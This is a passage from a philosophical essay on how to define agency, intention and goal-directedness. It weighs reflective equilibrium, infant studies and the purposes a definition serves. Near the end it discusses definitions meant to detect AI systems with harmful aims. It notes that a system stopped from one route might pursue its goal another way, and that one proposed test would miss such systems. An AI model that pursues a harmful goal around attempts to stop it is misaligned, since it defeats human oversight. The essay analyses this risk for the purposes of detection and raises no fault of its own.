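The stipulation reply is in tension with the argument from recognition. Someone who used both without restriction could count people's judgments as support for a definition when they agree with it and ignore them when they do not.

One way to reconcile these views is to require a definition to agree with intuition in clear cases and to use it to settle unclear ones. The definition would have to count the ant as an agent, exclude the rock and imply that Bob intended to get the insurance payment. We could then use it to settle whether a thermostat is an agent, which ordinary usage leaves open. We would accept a definition that overturned a clear case only if we gained something in return, as we did when we stopped classifying whales as fish.

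We still need to know which cases are clear. Agreement isn't enough to show this, so it would be better to rely on the kinds of judgment that we have found to be accurate.

This resembles reflective equilibrium, a method of testing our principles and our judgments about particular cases against each other and revising either when they conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes this as seeking coherence among the widest set of beliefs. Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, considers it ordinary scientific method under a new name. Scientists may reject an awkward observation as noise or attribute it to interference, but if neither is plausible, they have to change the theory.

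Rejecting a judgment should therefore require a reason other than its disagreement with the definition. We have such a reason for judgments that change with the speed of a video, but not for the judgment that the mistaken robot wanted to deliver its parcel.

Disagreement with people counts more against a definition when people are more accurate. Suppose they are right about 95% of some set of yes-or-no cases, and a definition disagrees with them about 20%. One side is wrong in each disagreement, and people are wrong in only 5% of all the cases, so the definition must be wrong in at least 15%. But observers were right about only 51.9% of unselected bottle grasps. A method that agreed with them about 80% of those grasps would have to be wrong about at least 28%. Agreement this high therefore counts against a method when people are nearly guessing.

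AI researchers have had a similar debate about how to define goal-directedness. Some treat intuitions about simple cases like experimental data, and think a definition should match most of them and reject one only for a good reason. Others would look for a definition that makes the arguments about AI risk work, and conclude that those arguments are wrong if there isn't one. The two approaches overlap in practice. Writers on AI risk often find it intuitive that a goal-directed system considers the long-term effects of its actions, but Dennett gives this no special importance. The intuition probably comes from the dangers these writers have in mind, so testing a definition against it partly tests whether the definition suits their purpose.

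Both sides assume that there is a concept worth capturing. Steward (2009) defends this assumption for agency in *Animal Agency*, arguing that philosophers who disagree about whether animals are agents seem to have a real disagreement and are not just using different definitions. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) takes the more sceptical view that goal-directedness is not an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. If so, people's success at recognising agents shows that their own way of modelling agents fits some systems well. That would still be a reason to look for simpler models that fit, but it would not show that all such models have to capture the same property.

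### Skill without a definition

Even if such a property exists, people's ability to recognise it doesn't mean it has a short definition. Cano Córdoba notes that Shoham and Leyton-Brown's well-known textbook on multiagent systems calls the attempt to define intention formally "the road to hell".

Most of us can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but couldn't write instructions that would let a stranger do it. Fluent English speakers can tell at once when a sentence is ungrammatical, yet linguists still have no complete set of rules for the language.

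A passport number can identify a friend even though face recognition is complicated, because who she is doesn't depend on how we recognise her. But grammar depends much more closely on what speakers accept, so a complete set of rules may have to be nearly as complicated as their ability to judge sentences.

If an intention is a pattern in what an agent would do, it is more like the friend's identity, and a short definition could capture it without describing how people detect it. But if agency is a status that people confer, as Timaite and Castelle argue, it is more like grammar, and Mindermann and Armstrong's conjecture that reasonable explanations of human behaviour are complex would be a more serious obstacle.

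Research on infants suggests that at least part of the skill is simple. Steward describes an experiment by György Gergely and colleagues in which twelve-month-olds watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a large circle. After the experimenters removed the obstacle, the infants looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it took the direct route, which suggests that the needless jump surprised them. Gergely and Gergely Csibra think that infants expect an agent to reach its goal as efficiently as the situation allows, and that they can do so without attributing beliefs to the agent.

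That rule is short, and it resembles Gietelink Oldenziel's proposal to block an ant's route to sugar. But it describes how infants interpret movement, and they attributed goals to circles that had none. Steward also discusses Biro and Leslie's theory that infants begin with a few cues, such as whether a thing moves by itself, and gradually learn which other features tend to accompany them. If so, adults' skill could have a simple basis and still depend on a lot of learning that is hard to write down.

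### How much mismatch each use allows

Brun (2015) distinguishes explication, which redesigns concepts for theoretical purposes, from redesigning them for other purposes. Pinder suggests judging a new concept's fruitfulness by the aim it was introduced to serve. For instance, when astronomers redefined "planet" in a way that excluded Pluto, they wanted a principled classification, so the definition did not need to appear in any scientific laws.

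A definition used only for prediction can depart from intuition as far as we like. Suppose the best way to predict a robot's route is to treat the robot as wanting clean wheels. That description can sound odd, as long as it keeps predicting the route when the robot's circumstances change.

A definition used to assign blame is less free to depart from intuition, especially where courts rely on jurors' own understanding of intent. If a court used Ward and colleagues' definition alone, many people would object to the verdict on Alice's car, because they readily call foreseen harm intentional. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* points out that Duff's definition does not explicitly require the agent to plan. A juror who thought of intention as planning might therefore reject a finding that a simple learned agent had intended harm. The law can still depart from ordinary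 usage, as the Model Penal Code does, but its categories then have to be explained to the people who apply them.

When a definition is used to detect harmful aims, the kind of mismatch with intuition matters more than the number of mismatches. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 AI systems have a harmful aim. One definition identifies all 10 but also flags 50 harmless systems. Another identifies 6 and flags no harmless ones. The second is right about 996 systems and the first about only 950, but the second misses four systems with harmful aims.

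Knowing a system's aims helps us predict what it will do after we stop it. Unlike Bob, someone who wanted Alice's car destroyed might look for another way to do it if we stopped them. We would miss this difference if we tried to avoid the problem by looking for any harmful effects, whether or not the system aims at them.

The Intentional Agency Experiment errs in the more dangerous direction, because it classifies any agent that makes a poor enough first choice as lacking the goal. Gietelink Oldenziel can stipulate that such an agent doesn't have the goal, but the agent may keep pursuing it.
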